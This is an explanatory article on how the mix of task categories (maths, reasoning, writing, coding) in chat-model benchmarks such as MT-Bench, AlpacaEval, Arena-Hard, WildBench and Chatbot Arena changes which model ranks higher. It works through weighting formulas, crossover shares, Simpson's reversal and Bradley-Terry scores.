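# How the mix of task categories in a chat evaluation affects which model appears stronger: the case of maths and reasoning prompts

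## How a chat evaluation turns many prompts into one score

A chat evaluation tests the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator collects the models' answers to many prompts, has people or another language model judge them, and combines the judgments into one aggregate score per model. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, and leaderboards rank models by them.

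The prompts are grouped into categories by the skill they call for, such as maths, reasoning, coding or creative writing. The mix of a test set is the share of its prompts in each category. One model is rarely better than another by the same margin in every category. A model can therefore score higher than its rival on a test set heavy in maths but lower on one heavy in writing, even though neither model has changed.

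Older benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, need no judge, because a program can check which option the model picked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argued that such tests could not tell a raw language model from a version tuned for conversation, although users strongly preferred the tuned one. It proposed a fixed set of open-ended questions (MT-Bench) and a public voting site (Chatbot Arena), to be used alongside the older tests. Most later chat evaluations resemble one of these two.

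### A maths prompt and a writing prompt

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science knowledge, and humanities and social science. Every question has two turns, an opening request and a follow-up.

One of the maths questions gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The follow-up asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. The first answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, so the answer to the follow-up is x = 2, which is the only real solution. One of the writing questions asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

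The model under test answers both the blog post prompt and the maths question, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, grades the answers. For the blog post, the grading instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For the maths question, the instructions list only correctness and helpfulness, and they include a reference solution that GPT-4 produced beforehand, to help prevent it from approving wrong answers.

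Suppose the model finds f(2) but gets the root wrong, and writes a good blog post but starts a few sentences with the wrong letter. GPT-4 might give it 10 and 3 for the maths, and 9 and 7 for the writing. The MT-Bench score is the mean of these four scores and the 156 others. Getting the root right would raise that mean by at most 7/160, or about 0.04 points.

A whole category matters much more. A model that averages 3 instead of 8 over the 20 maths ratings loses 0.63 points. LMSYS, the research collective behind both evaluations, launched MT-Bench in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). On that leaderboard, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94, Claude-v1 7.90 and Claude-instant-v1 7.85. A 0.63-point loss from one of the eight categories is seven times the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores, so it was enough to decide their order.

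### Win rates against a reference model

Rating one answer at a time takes little compute, but Zheng and colleagues warned that these ratings can shift when the judge model changes and can miss small differences between two good answers. The usual alternative is to show the judge two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model.

AlpacaEval, which a Stanford group released in 2023, works this way. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of Stanford's Alpaca chatbot. Its first version compared every model with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and later ones with GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the score as

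$$\text{win rate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(z_m, z_b, x)\,]$$

where $x$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the reference model $b$, and $f$ is the probability that the judge prefers $z_m$. The expectation is an average over all 805 instructions. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

If the judge prefers the tested model's maths answer with probability 0.95 and its blog post with probability 0.40, the win rate over those two prompts is 67.5%. Against a reference model that is better at maths, the 0.95 might fall to 0.50 and the win rate to 45%, so the win rate also depends on the reference model's strengths. Dubois and colleagues account for this in their 2024 revision, which uses a regression to predict the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difficulty of the instruction for the reference model, and the difference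 in length between the two answers. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. Instructions to be brief or detailed moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, as they describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, used GPT-4 Turbo to score each prompt on seven qualities, including problem-solving and technical accuracy, and discarded the low-scoring ones. They then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500. Because filtering by these qualities favours technical prompts, selecting "hard" prompts also affected the mix of task categories.

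The judge compares each answer with the reference model's on a five-step scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judge models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the version 2.0 code counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. A category in which answers are plainly right or wrong probably produces more strong preferences, which would give it more weight in the score than its share of the prompts.

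Yorke also measured how much of such a score is noise. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and both models' answers held fixed, rerunning the evaluation changed the overall score by about one point on a scale of 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the reference model, so the changes mostly cancelled. Averaging over hundreds of prompts greatly reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't correct for a lopsided mix of prompts, which shifts the score in the same direction on every run.

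*WildBench* uses both ratings and comparisons. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) selected its 1,024 difficult tasks, in 12 categories, from a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, and tried to keep the proportions of the original logs. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, works from a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For the WB-Score, it rates each answer from 1 to 10; the evaluators then subtract 5, the rating for a borderline answer, and double the result. For the WB-Reward, it compares the answer with those of three reference models of different strength, and each comparison earns between −1 (much worse) and +1 (much better). Both scores are averages over all the tasks.

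### Bradley–Terry scores from human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, takes its prompts from visitors instead of a fixed test set. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. The function question and the Hawaii blog post would each yield one vote, from the visitor who asked for it.

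Different pairs of models meet on different prompts, so a raw count of wins would reward a model for weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the chance that it beats a model $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with a lead of 1 has a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The platform previously used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. In June 2023, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5-turbo by 97 points, which implies it would win about 64% of their head-to-head comparisons.

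Chiang and colleagues correct for the fact that the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, but the formula has no term for the prompt. A model's strength is therefore an average over whatever visitors asked. If visitors start asking more maths questions, the strengths can change even when the models haven't.

### Which of these evaluations are still in use

Arena began in April 2023, had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It has since shortened its name from LMArena to Arena. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

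Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard is also in use. In October 2026, Yorke used its 500 hard prompts, now 253 coding and 247 maths, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the reference model. This version also has a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts.

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are mostly out of use. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left later models little room to score higher. When Li and colleagues compared leading models of early 2024, MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of the pairs with confidence, against 87.4% for Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval leaderboard was last officially updated in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, an explainer by the software vendor Klu. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from October, still lists both among its benchmarks. WildBench came out in two versions, in March and May 2024, and its published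 results cover models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Why maths and reasoning prompts behave differently

Many maths and reasoning prompts have one answer that anyone can check. The function question has a right value, and a model that reports f(2) = 6 has failed however well it explains itself. A dull blog post is still a blog post, and two readers may disagree about how dull it is. So one model can fall very far behind another in maths while staying close in writing. Zheng and colleagues published win rates by category for four models of 2023, each averaged over its opponents on MT-Bench:

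| Model | Writing | Humanities | Reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.2% | 72.2% | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 63.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 39.7% | 47.5% | 20.1% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 15.1% | 10.1% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

The category gap is one model's score minus another's within a category. Between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, the gap is 11 points in writing and 46 in maths. Maths and reasoning prompts don't always produce large gaps, however. The same two models are only 12 points apart in reasoning, and GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by only 2 points in maths, since both failed some of the hardest questions. Each figure is also based on only ten questions, which is another reason not to generalise from them.

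With newer models, the wider gap can be in creative writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports Arena-Hard 2.0 results for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, and the general-purpose GPT-4.1. Set to high effort, o3-mini leads by 66.1 to 60.6 on the hard prompts but trails by 55.5 to 78.6 on creative writing. As in 2023, the gaps differ greatly from category to category.

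Training is one reason. A developer can automatically reward a model for each correct final answer in maths, but can't check a blog post that way. Training on conversations may also improve a model's prose much more than its algebra. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and in the table above that training added 37 points in humanities, 25 in writing, 12 in reasoning and 10 in maths. In a related experiment, Zheng and colleagues tuned the smaller LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

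### Two ways to average

An aggregate score needs a rule for combining categories. Let $n_c$ of the $N$ prompts belong to category $c$, and let $s_c$ be a model's average score there. The item-weighted average counts every prompt equally, so large categories count for more:

$$S_{\text{item}} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, s_c$$

The category-weighted average uses weights $w_c$ that the evaluator chooses and that add up to 1, often equal ones:

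$$S_{\text{cat}} = \sum_c w_c\, s_c$$

Take a test set of eight writing prompts and two maths prompts, with ratings from 1 to 10.

| | Writing (8 prompts) | Maths (2 prompts) | Item-weighted | Category-weighted, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Model B | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

With the same answers and ratings, model A wins by the item-weighted average, which counts every prompt equally, and model B wins by the category-weighted average, which counts every category equally. The two averages are the same in MT-Bench because every category has ten questions. AlpacaEval and WildBench report item-weighted averages, so whoever picked the prompts also set the category weights, while on Arena visitors set them through the prompts they submit.

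Weighting categories equally also has a drawback, because judging errors count for more in categories with fewer prompts. In the small example, each maths prompt carries a quarter of the category-weighted score and each writing prompt a sixteenth, so a careless verdict on a maths answer affects the score four times as much as one on a blog post.

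## The arithmetic of how a change of mix reverses a ranking

In the example of eight writing prompts and two maths prompts, model A won when all prompts had equal weight but lost when the two categories had equal weight. Simple algebra shows how far the mix must shift to reverse a ranking, and why some rankings can't be reversed.

Both ways of averaging give model A a weighted sum of its category scores, $S_A = \sum_c w_c\, s_{A,c}$, and differ only in the weights $w_c$. In *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online shops, each task's weight is its share of the queries. If model B answers the same prompts, A's lead is

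$$L = S_A - S_B = \sum_c w_c\, d_c, \qquad d_c = s_{A,c} - s_{B,c}$$

where $d_c$ is the category gap. The lead is therefore a weighted average of the category gaps, and always lies somewhere between the smallest gap and the largest.

### The crossover share

Take a test set with only writing and maths prompts, and let $w$ be the share of maths. A's lead is

$$L(w) = (1-w)\,d_W + w\,d_M = d_W - w\,(d_W - d_M)$$

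where $d_W$ and $d_M$ are A's gaps on writing and maths. This is a straight line, which starts at $d_W$ when there is no maths and ends at $d_M$ when there is nothing else. Setting it to zero gives the crossover share, at which the two models tie:

$$w^* = \frac{d_W}{d_W - d_M}$$

Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on writing and trails it by 14 on maths. The ranking reverses when the share of maths prompts passes 6 / (6 + 14), or 30%.

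| Maths share | A's lead |
|---|---|
| 3% | 5.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | −4.0 |

Each extra percentage point of maths prompts lowers A's score by 0.2 points. An evaluator would recommend A if 25% of the prompts were maths and B if 50% were, without making a mistake in either case.

A change of mix can reverse the ranking only if one model leads on writing and the other on maths. If A led by 6 points on writing and by 2 on maths, the formula would give a crossover share of 150%, which no test set can have. A's lead would shrink as the maths share grew, but never below 2 points.

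With more than two categories, the effect of adding maths prompts depends on which categories they replace. Moving a share $\delta$ of the prompts from category $j$ to maths changes A's lead by $\delta\,(d_M - d_j)$, so the lead falls most when maths replaces the category where A does best relative to the other model. If the other categories all shrink in proportion, the crossover formula still holds, with $d_W$ replaced by A's average gap on the non-maths prompts.

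The formula also works for other pairs of categories, such as the two parts of Arena-Hard 2.0. o3-mini leads GPT-4.1 by 5.5 points on the hard coding and maths prompts and trails it by 23.1 on creative writing. The two models would tie if hard prompts made up 23.1 / 28.6, or 81%, of the prompts. Pooling the 500 hard prompts and the 250 creative ones would put GPT-4.1 about 4 points ahead.

A crossover share is only as accurate as the gaps used to calculate it. If A's true gap on maths were −10 instead of −14, the crossover share would be 37.5%. The calculation also assumes that added maths prompts resemble the existing ones. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a model with a win rate of 95% on algebra questions and 92% on advanced number theory, whose strength was in difficult computation, not routine problems. Doubling the maths share of a test set by adding simple sums could do very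 little to raise that model's overall win rate.

### Changes of level, margin and order

When the maths share rises, both models' scores may fall together, the lead may grow or shrink, or the order may reverse. The aggregate scores from a single mix don't show which will happen. The next table compares model A with three invented models that all score 73 when 10% of the prompts are maths. One of them is model B from the crossover example.

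| Model | Writing | Maths | Aggregate at 10% maths | Aggregate at 50% maths | A's lead at 50% maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 77 | 65 | |
| B | 74 | 64 | 73 | 69 | −4 |
| C | 76 | 46 | 73 | 61 | 4 |
| D | 77 | 37 | 73 | 57 | 8 |

At 10% maths, A leads B, C and D by 4 points each. When the maths share rises, A's score falls from 77 to 65, but only B overtakes it. C also loses 12 points, so A stays 4 ahead. D is much weaker at maths, so A's lead over it doubles. A's fall is the same in all three comparisons, so it isn't evidence that A has got worse or is likely to lose its rank.

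*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports WildBench scores by category for more than 50 models and training checkpoints. GPT-4o beats the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in all five categories, with its smallest lead on creative tasks (21.7 points) and its largest on maths (35.7 points). No mix of these categories could put GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead, but changing the mix could change GPT-4o's lead by up to 14 points.

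### GPT-4o against a much smaller model

DRIFT is a method of training a chatbot on conversations in which users were dissatisfied with an answer. Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and also tried a version of the method on UltraFeedback, a set of answers that GPT-4 had scored. After two rounds on UltraFeedback, the small model (Qwen2.5-14B-UltraFeedback-DRIFT-iter2 in full, here "the DRIFT model") almost matched GPT-4o on WildBench:

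| | GPT-4o | DRIFT model | GPT-4o's lead | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 59.12 | 59.48 | −0.36 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning | 60.21 | 61.05 | −0.84 | 1.25 |
| Maths | 57.29 | 59.44 | −2.15 | 1 |
| Information seeking | 58.61 | 58.66 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 60.47 | 57.64 | 2.83 | 1.25 |
| *Average with equal weights* | 59.14 | 59.25 | −0.11 | |
| *Published total* | 59.30 | 59.27 | 0.03 | |

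The DRIFT model scores higher than GPT-4o in four of the five categories, all except coding. It leads by 0.11 points when the categories are weighted equally, but GPT-4o leads by 0.03 in the published totals.

The difference comes from the category weights. Lin and colleagues weight every WildBench task equally, and merge the categories into these five for analysis (the "maths" column also includes data analysis). Wang and colleagues describe the total in their table as a weighted average of the five category scores, but don't list the weights. The weights in the last column are inferred from the totals. Divided by their sum of 4.75, they reproduce both models' totals exactly, and those of a dozen other models in the table to within 0.01. They are round numbers, which suggests that someone chose them instead of counting prompts. They give coding and reasoning 26% of the score each, maths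 21%, information seeking 16% and creative tasks 11%.

A small change in these weights would reverse GPT-4o's lead. If one percentage point of weight moved from coding to maths, GPT-4o would lose 0.05 points and fall behind the DRIFT model. If the weight taken from coding were instead spread over the other four categories in proportion to their current shares, the two models would tie when coding had 25.7% of the weight, just below its current 26.3%.

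The margins between GPT-4o and the DRIFT model on WildBench are far too small to rank them. On the published scale, a one-point change in the judge's rating of a single answer changes that answer's score by 20 points and the average over 1,024 tasks by about 0.02. GPT-4o's lead would vanish if the judge rated two of its answers one point lower. On Arena-Hard, Yorke found that rerunning the judge changed the overall score by about one point. Rankings based on human votes are similarly uncertain. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that most models still had wide confidence intervals when ranked on a single category of prompt. If GPT-4o and the DRIFT model differ at all on WildBench, it is probably in coding and maths.

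Category weights can't explain every difference between published scores. GPT-4o scored 65.3 in Lin and colleagues' 2024 paper and 59.30 in the DRIFT table. None of its five category scores in the DRIFT table is above 60.47, so no weighted average of them could reach 65.3. The judging has probably also changed, which makes comparing a score from one table with a score from the other meaningless.

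### Why a small category can decide the order

Each category contributes its weight multiplied by its gap, $w_c\, d_c$, to the lead. A large category has almost no effect on the models' order if they all score about the same in it, while a small category with very unequal scores can affect it a lot.

WildBench scores vary most in maths. Among the models that Wang and colleagues did not train, the best maths score is 35.7 points above the worst. The range is almost as wide in coding, at 35.5 points, but only 26.8 in reasoning, 22.6 in creative tasks and 22.1 in information seeking. So a typical maths gap affects the overall score more than one would expect from maths' 21% weight.

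Two other open models in the table, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2-72B, are a good example. The contributions below use the inferred weights.

| | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2-72B | Mistral-Nemo's lead | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 54.57 | 49.92 | 4.65 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | 47.41 | 46.85 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Maths | 35.63 | 40.95 | −5.32 | −1.12 |
| Information seeking | 51.93 | 49.50 | 2.43 | 0.38 |
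| Coding | 39.72 | 39.81 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| *Published total* | 44.38 | 44.50 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Mistral-Nemo leads in three categories that carry more than half the weight and is nearly level in coding, so it is behind overall only because of its maths score. With equal weights it would be ahead by 0.45 points, because creative tasks, its best category, would count for almost twice as much. Both margins are again too small to rank the models, but the contributions show how a deficit in one category can offset leads in three others.

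How large a gap does a small category need? Maths outweighs everything else when

$$w\,|d_M| > (1-w)\,|d_{\text{rest}}|$$

where $d_{\text{rest}}$ is the average gap on all the other prompts and has the opposite sign. At a maths share of 20%, the maths gap must be more than four times the average gap elsewhere. At 10% it must be more than nine times as large, and at 3% more than 32 times. Leading models often score within a point or two of each other on most prompts, so a factor of four is quite possible. A factor of 32 is possible only if they are almost exactly level everywhere else.

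Very small categories usually have little effect on the overall score. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, report that questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of the prompts on Arena. In an ordinary average, a 30-point gap between two models on SQL would shift the overall gap by only 0.18 points. A company that wants a chatbot for its database would therefore learn almost nothing from the overall ranking. The strong algebra model in *Who Defines "Best"?* likewise gains little in the overall ranking, because algebra questions account for only a small share of the votes.

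### Simpson's reversal

So far both models have answered the same prompts. If each model receives a different mix of prompts, one model can lead in every category and still trail overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox or Simpson's reversal. Suppose that models A and B are each compared 1,000 times with the same opponents on a voting site. A is added when visitors are mostly asking maths questions, and B when they are mostly asking for help with writing.

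| | Writing wins | Maths wins | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |
| Model B | 600 of 800 (75%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |

A is 5 points better in both categories and 19 points worse overall. To see where the 19 points come from, let $w_c$ be the category shares that A met and $v_c$ those that B met. Then

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_c v_c\, d_c + \sum_c (w_c - v_c)\, s_{A,c}$$

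The first sum is A's lead on B's mix of prompts, which is 5 points. The second is the 24 points A loses by being tested on its own mix instead. That mix switches 60% of the comparisons from writing to maths, where A's win rate is 40 points lower, and 60% of 40 is 24.

When both models answer the same prompts, $w_c$ equals $v_c$ and the second sum is zero. If A leads in every category, the first sum is positive, so a reversal is impossible. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, similarly prove that with two groups the paradox can occur only if the two sides have different numbers of cases in at least one group. The paradox also requires each side's success rate to differ between the groups. A model that won as often in maths as in writing would have the same total under any mix of the two.

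Sometimes combining the groups removes the difference rather than reversing it. In Edward Simpson's 1951 example, one side has the lower rate in both groups (57% against 62%, and 40% against 44%), but both combined rates are 50% (6 of 12 and 20 of 40). Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also cite a full reversal from the Covid-19 pandemic. At one point Italy had a higher overall fatality rate than China, although its rate was lower in every age group.

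The crossover case is less surprising than Simpson's reversal, in which one model is better in every category but has the lower total. In a crossover, each model is better in some categories, so the overall ranking has to match some categories and not others. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay classify the two cases separately because of this difference.

MT-Bench and WildBench give every model the same prompts and average the ratings, which rules out Simpson's reversal. A fixed set of prompts isn't enough for every kind of score. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares plain averages with scores that divide one total by another. Accuracy is a plain average because every example adds exactly 1 to the denominator. In other common measures of language software, such as F1 and BLEU, the denominator depends partly on the model's output, so the overall score can differ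 from the average over individual examples.

When a win rate leaves out ties, its denominator can differ between models. Suppose A and B each answer the same 100 writing prompts and 100 maths prompts, and a judge compares their answers with a reference model's. A wins 16 of 20 decided comparisons in writing and 32 of 80 in maths. B wins 60 of 80 in writing and 7 of 20 in maths. These counts give the same percentages as the table above, so A again leads in both categories but trails overall, 48% to 67%. Counting each tie as half a win fixes the denominator at 100 per category, and B then leads in both categories and overall.

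On a voting site like Arena, models join and retire while visitors' questions change, so two models' votes can easily come from different mixes of prompts. Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily help, because Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that the paradox can appear, vanish and reappear indefinitely as data accumulate. Arena gives less weight to each vote between models that are often paired, but this doesn't change the mix of prompts within each pair.

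### Why a pooled Bradley–Terry score is not an average of category scores

Arena publishes Bradley–Terry scores for categories as well as an overall score. It would be natural to assume that the overall score is a weighted average of the category scores, but it isn't, even if all models meet the same mix. Frick and colleagues explain why. They let a model's strength $\theta(z)$ depend on the prompt $z$. The chance that A beats B over a whole mix of prompts $Q$ is then

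$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int \sigma\big(\theta_A(z) - \theta_B(z)\big)\, dQ(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a lead in strength into a chance of winning. The integral averages these chances, not the strengths, and $\sigma$ is a curve. It is steep around zero, where the models are evenly matched, and nearly flat at the ends. Raising a lead in strength from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of winning, whereas raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3.

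Suppose A leads B by 4 in writing and trails by 1 in maths, and three-quarters of the prompts are maths.

| | Writing (25%) | Maths (75%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead in strength | 4 | −1 | 0.25 (weighted average) |
| A's chance of winning | 98.2% | 26.9% | 44.7% |

The weighted average of the category scores puts A ahead by 0.25. But A wins only 44.7% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry fit to those votes puts it behind by 0.21. A's very large lead in writing raises its weighted average a lot, but A can't win more than 100% of the writing votes.

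With more than two models, a model's score also depends on its opponents. After averaging over prompts, generally no single set of strengths reproduces every pair's win rate, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair met. An Arena ranking therefore can't be reweighted precisely from its category scores alone. Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict the strengths of 130 models on any given prompt. For a target mix, they compute every pair's chance of winning on each prompt and then fit a new set of strengths to the results. In tests on maths prompts and Chinese prompts, a sample of 100 to 250 prompts was enough to produce a ranking close to the one fitted directly to votes in that category.

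Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that pooling votes hides real disagreement between groups of users. In about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models, they found that 72% of the decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that each could be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because as many votes can cancel when all users have the same tastes. If one model wins 64% of its votes against another, as GPT-4 was expected to do against GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, the 36% it loses cancel an equal number of wins, so 72% of the votes cancel. Better evidence comes from splitting the votes into groups. Separate rankings for each language predicted votes much better than the overall ranking did, while separate rankings for each task were hardly better than the overall one, so the mix of languages may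 matter more than the mix of tasks in these data.

WildBench also has an Elo rating, which can rank models in a different order from its average score. According to *WB-Elo Computation*, a technical note on the method, the rating starts from a model's Arena score, or from 1,000 if it has none. A program compares the ratings of every pair of models on each of the 1,024 tasks. To filter out noise, it counts a win only if one answer is rated at least 3 points higher, and otherwise a tie. In the DRIFT table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 20 Elo points above the DRIFT model, although its total score is 4.6 points lower. Reweighting the five categories could not produce this order, because the DRIFT model scores higher in all five. Claude's Arena starting score may have helped it, as may the rule that turns small differences into ties.

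## What the test sets contain and what people ask chatbots

In the crossover example, model A led on writing, model B led on maths, and they tied when 30% of the prompts were maths. Maths makes up about 3% of AlpacaEval, 12.5% of MT-Bench and nearly half of the hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0. If the gaps between the models in each category stayed the same, A would win by 5.4 points on AlpacaEval's mix and by 3.5 on MT-Bench's, but lose by 3.9 on the Arena-Hard prompts. Which result matters to a chatbot's users depends on what they ask it.

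### The mix in fixed test sets

MT-Bench has eight categories of equal size, so maths and reasoning together make up a quarter of the questions, as do writing and roleplay together. AlpacaEval and the first version of Arena-Hard came without category labels. In 2024, Lin and colleagues sorted the prompts in both sets into 12 categories to compare them with WildBench. They based the categories on an earlier analysis of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and on their own labels of what each user wanted.

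More than 50% of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are information seeking, 6% are coding and 3%, or about 24, are maths. Many of the instructions are easy, such as a question about the capital of Australia, and more than 20 ask for recipes, so the set has roughly as many recipe requests as maths problems. Arena-Hard, by contrast, is more than 57% coding and debugging. A developer who tested a model on both sets in 2024 was mostly measuring how well it answered simple questions on AlpacaEval and how well it programmed on Arena-Hard.

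The hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0 are about half coding and half maths, and creative writing has a separate score. MT-Bench and WildBench also give separate results for writing or creative tasks, but AlpacaEval gives a single win rate for all its instructions.

### What visitors ask on Arena

The company behind Arena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives the share of prompts in seven categories from late May onwards:

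| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.33% |
| Coding | 25.78% |
| Instruction following | 21.01% |
| Multi-turn | 17.76% |
| Long query | 13.46% |
| Creative writing | 11.65% |
| Maths | 6.94% |

DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, classified each prompt by whether it was hard and whether it involved maths, creative writing or instruction following. LMArena counted only the first vote in each session so that long sessions would not dominate.

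The shares add up to about 134% because the categories overlap. A long, difficult request for a Python program could count as a hard prompt, a coding prompt and a long query. The weights in a category-weighted average must add up to 1, so these shares can't serve as the weights. A rise in one category's share also needn't mean a fall in another's.

LMArena launched in April 2023 but tracks the shares only from the start of 2024. By summer 2025, the shares of hard prompts and coding were substantially higher than before 17 April 2025, while those of maths, creative writing and instruction following were lower. Some of this change came from a switch to a new labelling model. The new model was stricter about instruction following, which explains most of that category's fall. It also recognised 60% of the hard prompts in a small test, compared with 49% for the old model, so the rise in hard prompts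 may overstate how much harder visitors' questions became.

*Who Defines "Best"?* sorted the same data by topic, assigning each prompt to only one. A language model wrote a short description of every prompt, a clustering program grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, and a stronger language model arranged the clusters under 53 headings and 8 broader ones. The researchers then corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the clusters. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, which is close to LMArena's 26% for coding, although the two methods have little in common. The researchers attribute this skew to the site's visitors, many of whom are software developers or AI practitioners.

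### Test sets with the same purpose but different subjects

*BenchHub* is a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, all labelled under one scheme. The paper that introduced it, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), used a small language model to label each question's subject and the skill it calls for. Among three tests of general ability, this model labelled 25.5% of questions as humanities and social science in Chatbot Arena, but more than half in both MMLU and MixEval. Almost all of MixEval's questions test knowledge or reasoning, and fewer than 0.3% concern values.

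The mix of subjects varies just as much between languages. English MMLU leans towards the humanities and social science, while 76.1% of KMMLU, its Korean counterpart, is science, technology, engineering and maths. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker in Korean or weaker in science, and the two totals can't show which.

A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to its contents. One of the researchers listed the subjects that each English benchmark's makers advertised, and 65.1% of the questions fell outside them. Labelling errors may account for part of this, since the labeller gets the subject wrong for about one question in eight. But ToolBench, which tests whether models can use software tools, does include questions that require knowing old basketball rosters. In the same project, resampling the questions could change the models' ranking.

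### What people ask ChatGPT

For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample covers free and paid consumer plans but excludes business accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to assign each message to one of 24 categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context, and merged the categories into seven topics. To check the method, they compared the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations.

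Practical guidance was the most common topic, steady at about 29% of messages. It includes how-to advice (8.5% of all messages) and tutoring (10.2%). Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, summarise, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. Fiction was the least common kind of writing.

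Mathematical calculation accounted for 3% of messages and programming for 4.2%. The share of maths is probably higher, because a student who asks for help with an equation may have been counted under tutoring. But even if every tutoring message were about maths, the total would be 13%, about the same as in MT-Bench and far below Arena-Hard 2.0. Technical help, which covers coding, maths and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5% of messages in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had turned to coding agents and to software that calls the models directly.

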